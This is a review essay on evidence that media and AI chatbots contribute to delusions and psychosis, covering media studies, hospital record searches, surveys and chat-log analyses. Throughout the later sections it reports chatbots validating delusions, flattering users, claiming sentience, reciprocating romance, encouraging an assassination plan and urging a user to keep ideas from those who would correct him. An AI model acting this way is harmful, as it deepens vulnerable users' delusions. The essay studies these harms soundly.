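Randomised trials provide better evidence, although for ethical reasons they test stories that researchers expect to help. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled six trials with people who were vulnerable to suicide. One group received a personal story about coping with a suicidal crisis, and the other received unrelated material of similar length, style and format. Suicidal thoughts were 0.22 standard deviations lower in the recovery-story group (0.04 to 0.39). If the scores followed a bell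 curve, the average person in that group would have had fewer suicidal thoughts than about 59% of the control group. Because the format was similar for both groups, this is a content effect. The effect was small, and the trials measured suicidal thoughts rather than deaths and followed people for four weeks at most.

The same story can help some patients and harm others. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* reports a trial in which recovery stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts a week later in 99 patients with mood disorders, but slightly increased them at an earlier check in 73 patients with other diagnoses. Averaging the results across all the patients would have hidden much of this difference.

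### Radio and the Martians

On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. The play is usually said to have caused a nationwide panic. The main source for this claim is a study, *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), in which the psychologist Hadley Cantril concluded that the play had frightened at least a million people, and that several thousand had run into the streets, driven away or called the police.

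Historians have since found the panic greatly exaggerated. In Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth*, W. Joseph Campbell points out that Cantril's total of 1.2 million combined listeners who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", and that Cantril never defined these words. Someone who simply enjoyed a gripping play could have counted as excited. *Anatomy of a Panic*, Time's review of Cantril's book, described the 1.2 million as people who ran for the exits, looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. A ratings survey that night, cited by Snopes, found that only 2% of respondents were listening to the play.

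Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow go further and argue that "almost nobody was fooled", as Poynter reports. They blame newspapers for the story of a mass panic, because newspapers were losing advertising to radio and had a reason to make it look dangerous. According to Freethink, researchers found that claims of hospitals treating listeners for shock were false. *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), a book extract in Salon that draws on nearly 2,000 letters to Welles and the broadcasting regulator, calls the mass panic largely a myth but accepts that the play scared a small fraction of its audience.

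Both the script and the medium contributed to this fear. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* explains that Welles told much of the story through simulated news reports, and that listeners had become used to real ones interrupting programmes during that year's war scare in Europe. According to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, between 40% and 50% of the audience tuned in late. They would have missed the opening and, unlike readers, couldn't turn back to it. The same script in print would probably have fooled nobody, and most radio plays didn't frighten anyone in this way. That looks like an interaction between content and medium, though nobody tested it.

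The frightened listeners had a false belief, but not a delusion. According to Prologue Magazine, many looked outside, tried another station or checked the newspaper's programme listings. A man who believes that Martians have landed but changes his mind when he hears dance music on the next station is not deluded, because he has responded to contrary evidence. The broadcast shows that radio could briefly mislead some healthy people, but has little bearing on whether radio could make anyone psychotic.

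### When the television speaks to a patient

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that delusions about the radio or television talking to the patient are not uncommon, but that nobody would reasonably say these devices cause psychosis.

Suppose a woman hears a forecast of rain and believes the presenter is warning her about her brother. Nearly everyone else watching hears the same words as an ordinary forecast, so the warning comes from her interpretation. If the channel had been showing football, she might well have found the warning in the commentary. A different programme would then have changed the details of her delusion but not her illness or her conviction, so television supplied only the theme.

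Late-night viewing might still have contributed to her illness through lost sleep, but it could do the same to a patient whose delusions are all about the neighbours. Torous's claim is a sensible clinical judgement, but it isn't based on comparing rates of psychosis between people who watch more television and people who watch less. Television content may affect outcomes other than psychosis. Hawley and colleagues mention research that linked the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, about a teenager's suicide, to later suicides among its young audience.

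### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on social media took place before the 2020 US presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week. Everyone was therefore asked to stay off for some time, and the groups differed by five weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

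Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both effects are small, and the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes tested. According to Business Today (2026), the researchers estimate that the Facebook effect is as large as if about 3.8% of users had changed their answer about how often they felt happy from "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect is less than a quarter of the average effect of psychological interventions (0.27) in a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark. The Facebook benefit seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

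The experiments mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with whatever people used instead, so they provide little evidence about the effect of time spent on screens. Data from participants' phones showed that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The two platforms differ from other apps in the posts they show and in features such as likes and friend lists, so the results combine the effects of content and medium.

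These outcomes all measure mood, and the experiments were too small to detect an effect on psychosis. If one participant in 4,000 would normally become psychotic each year, we would expect fewer than one case among all 35,442 participants during the five weeks in which the groups differed. Even if social media tripled the risk, the researchers would probably not have noticed.

### Case reports from social media

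The evidence on social media and delusions consists mostly of case reports. Yang and Crespi (2025), in *I tweet, therefore I am*, reviewed 155 articles on social media, psychosis, autism and related conditions. They propose that social media exaggerates people's tendency to work out what others are thinking, which they believe is already overdeveloped in psychosis. Users who post to an audience they can't see have to imagine its reactions, and they may wonder why a message marked as read got no reply.

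The 13 papers they found on psychosis all described individual cases. Another five papers described seven people with erotomania, the delusion that someone, often of higher status, is in love with them. These patients tended to find hidden messages in the other person's posts, supplying the meaning themselves as the television viewer did.

Unlike television, a social media feed responds to the user. The platform chooses posts based on what the person has looked at before, so a patient who thinks it is tracking him is partly right. Yang and Crespi mention a man who believed the search engine AltaVista was monitoring him because its name began with the same two letters as his own. His reason was delusional, but search engines do record what people search for. Such tracking could make a suspicion seem better founded, which would be more than supplying a theme. But the user still mostly sees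 posts that other people wrote without him in mind.

The studies of groups are inconsistent. Three of the five studies of schizotypal traits, which resemble mild symptoms of psychosis, found more online social activity in people with more of these traits. But another study found that people diagnosed with psychosis used social media less often than a comparison group. It also linked venting emotions online and looking at strangers' profiles to later increases in paranoia, which suggests that the kind of use may matter more than the amount. These studies don't establish cause. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from those of the experiments in unpredictable directions, and the results of these studies could be off in the same way.

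The closest precedent for the chatbot cases comes from Israel, where Nitzan and colleagues reported in 2011 on three people who became psychotic during intense online relationships. According to Yang and Crespi, the three had turned to social media because they lacked intimacy, and their symptoms began as their use increased. They mainly had delusions of reference, and two saw special meanings in their feeds and in messages from online friends. Bokhari and colleagues add in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* that none had a psychiatric history, and that all three were lonely or had recently suffered a loss and had relatively little experience with technology.

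Heavy use came before obvious symptoms in these cases, so the internet may have done more than supply a theme. But loneliness or bereavement could have led to both the heavy use and the psychosis. The illness could also have begun unnoticed and led the patients to withdraw from people around them and go online instead. Even if the online relationships did cause the illness, the harm might have come from what the other person wrote, from how much of the patient's life the exchange took up, or from the difficulty of judging a stranger's intentions through text.

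The table sorts the evidence by medium and outcome.

| Medium and evidence | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| News: counts of suicides after coverage | Suicide | Content effect, probably with an effect of dose |
| News and other media: trials of recovery stories | Suicidal thoughts | Content effect |
| Radio: the 1938 broadcast | Brief fear and false belief | Content and medium together |
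| Television: patients who think it speaks to them | Delusions | Theme |
| Social media: deactivation experiments | Mood | Small effect, content and medium combined |
| Social media: case reports | Delusions | Theme, with a causal role possible but untested |

Researchers have shown that media can affect mental health, but have barely tested whether media cause delusions. The rows on delusions contain no experiments or comparisons of rates, and the experiments in the other rows measured suicidal thoughts or mood. The evidence from older media therefore doesn't prove that media don't cause delusions.

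### Does it matter that a chatbot answers?

Carlbring and Andersson use this history to argue that "AI psychosis" is not a new threat. In their view, the clinical problem is the same with every medium, because the patient sees meaning or intent that isn't there. But a familiar illness can still become more common or more severe.

Carlbring and Andersson accept this, writing that interactivity "potentially changes the risk profile". They argue that psychological treatment balances support with gentle confrontation, and that a therapist should not go along with a delusion. Chatbots often avoid confrontation, so they may confirm an improbable belief or invite the user to develop it further, which would be a content effect. They also worry that a fluent, responsive system can seem authoritative or personal, which could be a medium effect. The qualifier "potentially" is appropriate because their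 concern rests on how chatbots respond, and they have no data on whether users become ill more often.

Torous, a clinician, says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because television is a one-way medium. But "AI really does talk to you", he says, and it feels very real.

With a chatbot, part of what the patient says may be true. Suppose a man tells his psychiatrist that ChatGPT has called his theory of gravity a breakthrough. The psychiatrist can't reply that he imagined the message or that it was meant for everyone, because he can show her the conversation. She has to persuade him that the chatbot was wrong, or that its praise means little because it praises many people's theories. The test that identified television as a theme also works differently here. The woman could find her warning in a forecast or a football match, but a chatbot that asked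 the man for evidence would not have given him the praise he relies on. He might have kept his belief anyway, and experiments can test whether people do.

People were getting replies by letter and telephone long before chatbots, and Nitzan's patients were exchanging messages with other people. But a human correspondent has to sleep, has other things to do and may lose patience with a strange idea. Torous says that chatbots can validate unreasonable thoughts, express romantic attraction and keep people in conversations lasting days, weeks or even months. Validation and romance are content, while the length of the conversations is dose. His comparison with television explains why chatbots could be more dangerous, but not which of these features would be responsible.

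## How often do clinicians see psychosis linked to chatbots, and what part does the chatbot play?

When newspapers began writing about "AI psychosis", Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came. However, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about patients' chatbot use, and most of what they described was bad. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento thought chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she assessed in a year for violent felony charges.

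These accounts may all be accurate, since a forensic psychiatrist and an outpatient clinic see very different people. But we can't tell from them how common the problem is, and clinicians may be counting different things.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

Torous complains that any case involving AI gets the same label. He wrote *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), a paper from Boston's Division of Digital Psychiatry, with Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, and Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia. The paper proposes sorting cases by which of four roles the AI played.

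| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | A father asks about pi, spends over 300 hours with a chatbot and comes to believe in formulas that alter reality | Content, medium or both |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms | An Australian woman's early symptoms get worse after a chatbot validates her distorted beliefs | Content, medium or both |
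| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story | A chatbot companion encourages a man's assassination plan, and he enters Windsor Castle with a crossbow | Content |
| Object | Is what the delusion is about | A person developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers | Usually theme only |

Torous uses the Windsor Castle and supernatural examples to explain those roles, and the other two cases seem to fit the roles beside them.

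Co-authoring is by definition a content effect, because the harm comes from a story the chatbot helps write. Torous says court records showed that the Windsor intruder's chatbot reinforced his claim to be an assassin and helped move him from idea to action.

By contrast, a chatbot that is the object of a delusion may not have helped cause it. Torous expects schizophrenia that is already developing to continue even if the chatbot is taken away. But Flathers and colleagues also mention a Florida man whose grief at losing access to a ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with the police. He could hardly have become so attached to the persona without talking to it, so the conversations probably contributed more than the theme of his delusion.

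The terms "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe the person's health beforehand and don't specify how the chatbot caused harm. The Australian woman's chatbot validated her beliefs, which suggests a content effect. In Torous's example of an amplifier, someone is managing a mental illness well until a chatbot romance keeps them up all night and they withdraw from other people. Lost sleep and isolation are medium effects, although the romantic content presumably keeps the person awake. Torous says that even when a chatbot looks like a catalyst, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people.

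A chatbot can play several roles in one case. It might worsen a man's existing paranoia by helping him write a story about his neighbours, which would make it both an amplifier and a co-author. Researchers who assign the chatbot a single role in each case have to choose between them, so their percentages depend partly on how they choose.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt searched their hospital's records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The hospital provided mental health care to 215,712 people between 1 December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and 15 April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers classified 28 of them, about 1 in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot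 use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI.

For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team searched patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were not about AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining records. That left 73 patients, including the two groups of 28 each and another 17 whose AI use the raters considered neutral. Counting every psychotic patient with AI in their notes would have produced more than two and a half times as many cases as the raters reported.

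The 28 patients with no recorded use suggest that people incorporate AI into delusions much as they did radio. In *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, Hudon and Pagé (2026) found 29 decisions in Quebec court records about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions involved AI or related technology, such as algorithmic surveillance. In 15 of them, the delusion centred on AI. Twelve of those 15 cases involved violence towards others, compared with 8 of the other 14, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hudon and Pagé selected cases by theme, whether or not the person had ever used a chatbot, so their figures can't show whether chatbots make anyone ill.

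### Why first episodes matter

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 patients (29%) who had AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use. The difference of 32 percentage points is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 7 to 57 points.

The comparison is useful because AI featured in the illness of both groups. If a chatbot only supplied a theme, talking to one should make no difference to the illness, and there would be no obvious reason for users to be at an earlier stage than non-users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about confusing new experiences. A chatbot that confirms a frightening explanation could do more harm to them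 than to someone who has held the same delusion for ten years.

But the gap could have other explanations. People in a first episode tend to be younger, and young people use chatbots more, so a group of chatbot users might include more first episodes even if the chatbots had no effect. The patients with neutral use were also chatbot users, yet first episodes were significantly less common among them than in the linked group. That makes it harder to explain the gap by use alone, though there were only 17 patients with neutral use.

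The raters' judgements could also have produced some of the gap. Clinicians are more likely to look for a trigger in a first episode of psychosis than in a new episode in someone who has been psychotic on and off for years. They may ask first-episode patients more about recent changes in their lives, and raters may be readier to blame a chatbot mentioned in the answers. Unrecorded chatbot use is less of a worry. Some patients in the group with no recorded use had probably talked to chatbots, but including them in that group would usually make the groups look more alike.

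The raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 of the linked cases (64%) and an object in 6 (21%). If each patient was assigned only one role, the catalyst and co-author roles together account for only four patients. If the chatbot was only a theme in the six object cases, it contributed to the illness in at most 22 patients.

The raters therefore thought a chatbot had started only a minority of the first episodes in the study. Only 11 of the 28 linked patients were beyond their first episode, so at least 7 of the 18 "amplifier" patients must have been in theirs. The raters evidently thought these patients' symptoms had begun before the chatbot made them worse. Torous describes the amplifier role more narrowly, as applying to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes it more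 broadly, including people with *prodromal* symptoms, the mild early signs that can precede a psychotic disorder. A young man who had been vaguely suspicious for two months before he first used ChatGPT would be an amplifier case under the review's description, but might be a catalyst case under Torous's.

The distinction matters for working out what caused the illness. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) connect the amplifier role with thinking habits already common in psychosis, such as jumping to conclusions. In previously healthy people, they suspect more ordinary weaknesses, such as confirmation bias and openness to social influence. Hospital notes can't reliably show which group a patient belongs to, because prodromal symptoms are easy to miss at the time and easy to recall falsely afterwards. The low share of catalyst cases is consistent with Torous's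 view that they are very rare, but the raters may have missed some.

### What the notes leave out

The study covers one hospital, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system. The researchers looked because their own clinicians had noticed a rise, so Vanderbilt may have had more cases than a typical hospital.

A bigger problem is that a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned it or a clinician asked, and the clinician then chose to record it. If, hypothetically, that happened for one affected patient in ten, the true number would be 280, or about 1 in 770. The count of 28 could also be too high, because some of those patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

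Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly over time. The excess could mean that the model was more harmful, but it could also mean that more people were using chatbots. ChatGPT grew from no users in late 2022 to 700 million by July 2025. Clinicians also heard much more about the problem in the later period and had more reason to ask about it. The records can't separate these explanations because the study did not count how many patients were using chatbots at each point.

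### Danish patients

Østergaard, whose 2023 editorial started the discussion, carried out a similar search in Denmark with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. Petrova recounts in *AI and mental health* (2026) that they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings of "ChatGPT" that they got from ChatGPT itself. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two of the researchers read them independently.

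They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions got worse in 11, the largest group. Six had worsening suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used chatbots to fixate on calories, which made their eating disorders worse. In a few others, the harm involved mania or compulsive use by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The 11 Danish patients whose delusions worsened represent a rate of about 1 in 4,900, compared with 1 in 7,700 for chatbot-linked psychosis at Vanderbilt. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, though the Danish search ended ten months earlier and used fewer terms. The similar rates in two health systems are mildly reassuring, but both teams relied on what clinicians happened to write down, so both rates could be too low for the same reason.

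In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff. He acknowledges that the study does not show that chatbots caused the harm. These patients were already in psychiatric care, and some would have got worse anyway.

The same notes describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or feeling less lonely. Comparing 32 with 38 is not a reliable way to weigh the good chatbots do against the harm, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot fed a patient's paranoia than that one explained her medication. The notes also don't show how many patients used chatbots with no noticeable effect, so nobody can work out the risk per user from this study.

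### Young adults at higher risk of psychosis

The hospitals did not ask everyone the same questions about chatbots, as a survey can. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through an online panel in July 2025 and analysed the answers of 952. They used a standard screening questionnaire about possible early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing these were. By this measure, 28% of the sample were at elevated risk. This means that a full clinical assessment would be more likely to find a problem, not that these people were psychotic.

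About nine in ten people in both risk groups had tried generative AI. Among those who had, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, and 46% thought of an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22%. Sessions of more than half an hour were about as common in both groups (13% in the elevated-risk group and 10% in the low-risk group, a difference within chance). Higher risk therefore went with more frequent use rather than longer sessions. Torous lists conversations of thousands of messages among the warning signs in public reports of harm, along with believing that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps talking to it by voice. The survey is consistent with this, since many short sessions can add up to thousands of messages, but measuring use only by session length would miss people who use chatbots often and briefly.

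Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. In some, AI is the theme of the belief. For instance, 14% of the elevated-risk group and 3% of the low-risk group agreed that others were using AI to harm them. Other statements describe a chatbot supporting a belief, which is closer to a content effect. In the elevated-risk group, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the low-risk group. Similarly, 24% of the elevated-risk group and 7% of the low-risk group agreed that AI helped them to understand secret messages meant only for them.

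These differences are large, but the method itself produces some of them. A person who reports odd or suspicious thoughts on the screening questionnaire is likely to report them again when asked about AI on the next page. A person's agreement that AI "helped" with secret messages also doesn't show what the chatbot wrote. It might have endorsed the idea, or it might have explained that newsreaders do not send private messages and been misunderstood.

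The survey questioned people only once, so, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge, it can't show whether heavy use was a cause or a sign of their symptoms. It does show that many young people with possible early symptoms discuss those symptoms, or something close to them, with chatbots. If the replies make delusions better or worse, that effect would matter for this group.

### OpenAI's 0.07%

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" and that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. Augustin and colleagues calculate that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is about half a million people.

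That is a lot of people, but the figure includes anyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the reason, so it isn't an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 is psychotic or manic in a given week, and these people use ChatGPT as often as everyone else. Then 0.1% of users would be ill even if ChatGPT had never affected anyone's health. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to know how many of the people in its figure would have been ill without ChatGPT.

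Detection is also difficult when the condition is rare. OpenAI explains in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000 would flag 0.05% of users by mistake, most of the 0.07%. OpenAI does not give the actual error rate and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

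The figure could also be too low. A man who calmly asks for help with a proof he thinks will overturn physics may show no sign of an emergency, even if he is deluded. OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and most AI-associated delusions occur without other psychotic symptoms. An estimate of emergencies may therefore leave out many people with these delusions.

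The 38 possibly harmed patients in Denmark are also about 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, but the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week.

### Have new cases of psychosis increased?

If chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, the number of new cases should rise. None of the studies above measured this. In June 2026, Shah and Morrin wrote in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that population studies were still needed to find out how often such cases occur. In August, *An Echo Chamber of One* described a causal relationship as not yet established.

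Torous has not seen a wave of new patients, which is some evidence against a large increase, since a psychosis specialist would probably notice if new patients doubled. He would not notice a small increase. In a region of 1.4 million people, about the size of Central Denmark, doctors would expect 350 new cases a year if 1 person in 4,000 became psychotic annually. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by as much as 37. Chatbots would have to add about one case for every ten expected before a single year's total stood out, and even then drug use, migration or a change in diagnostic habits might be responsible.

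National registers would have enough cases to detect a smaller rise, but researchers would need to link them to information on who used chatbots and how much. They would also need several years of data, because if chatbots mostly cause earlier psychosis in people who would have developed it later anyway, new cases would rise for a while and then fall back.

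## What do case histories and chat logs show about where the false belief came from?

Hospital notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote, so the clinic counts can't show whether patients brought their false beliefs to a chatbot or got them from one. Chat logs can show who mentioned an idea first, who added to it and how the chatbot replied to any doubts, but not what the user believed before typing anything, or how firmly.

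### Ms. A and her brother

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. They read her chat logs as well as her medical records, so her belief can be followed step by step.

Before she first used a chatbot, Ms. A had several risk factors but no delusion. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant that can cause psychosis. She had never been psychotic or manic, although she described a lifelong tendency towards "magical thinking". She had worked with language models and understood how they function.

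She started using GPT-4o after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. She asked some mundane questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made an AI copy of himself for her to find. The starting idea was therefore hers, and her sleep loss came from her job.

She then spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot more details about her brother. She pressed it to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy", which comes close to asking for fiction. ChatGPT at first replied that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and would let her build an AI that sounded like him. Software that imitates dead people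 does exist, so the claim had some basis, and it gave her a practical reason to keep looking when she was grieving and exhausted.

As her belief grew stronger, ChatGPT assured her that she was neither crazy nor stuck, but "at the edge of something". The idea had come from her, and the chatbot had supplied much of the supporting detail.

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, and sure that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Pierre and colleagues quote nothing from the logs that suggests a test, so the chatbot may have been the subject of that belief without being its source. Her doctors tried three antipsychotics in turn, stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and gave her a sedative for sleep. Her delusions disappeared completely, and she went home after seven days.

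Three months later, after going back to long conversations with ChatGPT, she relapsed. Drug researchers sometimes test a suspected side effect by stopping the drug and then giving it again. If the symptom goes away and comes back, the drug is a plausible cause. Her relapse resembles such a test, but almost everything else had changed back too, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT was the cause.

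| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chatbot conversations | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Encouragement from the chatbot | Yes | Not reported | Little |
| Lost sleep | Yes | Treated | Yes, from air travel |
| Stimulant | Yes | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Reduced | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | Stopped |

Stopping an antipsychotic can bring psychosis back without any other trigger, and in this case it coincided with stimulant use and lost sleep. We therefore can't separate the chatbot's effect on the relapse from the effects of these other factors.

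If anything, her second set of delusions counts slightly against the idea that the chatbot's words were the source. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and now also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. The new belief resembles the hacking delusions of the Los Angeles patients, many of whom fell ill before chatbots were common. But she had held the belief about her brother before, and returning to a belief may take less encouragement than forming it.

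Pierre and colleagues conclude that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her first episode. "Facilitating" seems right, because the logs contain specific replies that made her idea seem more plausible. But she had slept so little that she might have become ill even with a more sceptical chatbot.

### A man with no psychiatric history

In August 2026, psychiatrists in Denmark published the case of a man in his twenties who had few of Ms. A's risk factors. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he took no medication or drugs and drank only a little alcohol. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his relatives remembered him sleeping less on a trip near the start of his illness. He was under strain. He had a master's thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously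 ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

He mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks until, about three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that the chatbot knew him, and he began writing to it much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament. His belief is much like the plan to save the climate that Østergaard imagined in 2023.

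The chatbot seems to have contributed more to this belief than to Ms. A's. She came to it with a question about her brother, while he asked for an opinion of his character. ChatGPT confirmed his ideas, connected them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him, who were also the people most likely to correct him. But the belief developed over weeks of exchanges, so it is hard to say that either he or the chatbot invented it.

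The man is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. His case has fewer rival explanations than Ms. A's, so it is better evidence that a chatbot can help start an illness, but it is still not strong evidence. He was diagnosed with a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. A first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, in someone with no history of it, and severe stress can also bring one on. His psychiatrists read the log only months after he left hospital, by which time he had seen a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

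In other cases, AI seems to have contributed mainly through lost sleep, or to have added to an illness that drugs had started. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis who was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He was working longer and longer hours with AI and sleeping very little as a result. He called the police because he thought "unseen forces" were targeting him over that work. Caldwell and Ho think the AI use worsened his symptoms mainly through lost sleep, which would be an effect of the medium. The patient Shah and Morrin described had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine before he became manic, and ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening" afterwards.

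### How Moore and colleagues coded 391,562 messages

Case reports quote only a few messages, usually the most striking ones. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who believed, or whose families believed, that a chatbot had harmed them. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs for their model of mutual influence.

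The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional belief or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. There were far too many messages to code by hand, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3, which scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well a code fitted, using the three previous messages as context. A message needed a score of at least 7 to be given most codes, and at least 9 for those about harm and a few others.

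To check the results, three people independently judged each of 560 messages. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, which is moderate agreement. Gemini's mistakes were mostly finding a code where the human majority did not. In the 280 randomly picked messages, Gemini found the code in question 49 times and the human majority found it 25 times. The published rates are therefore probably too high for many codes. The last column of the table shows how many of Gemini's positive results the human majority confirmed.

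| What the message does | Average share of messages | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% of user messages | 7 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
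| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or an idea grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |

The figure for claims of sentience looks reliable, but the one for grand significance could easily be several times too high. Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, although their introduction says more than 80%. Their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which good assistants also do.

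The chatbots endorsed delusional beliefs about twice as often as the users expressed them. Chatbot messages also tend to be longer, which gives each one more room for a delusional statement, so the difference may not mean that the chatbots were leading the users.

### What came before longer conversations

Conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. They continued for over 50% more messages after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level.

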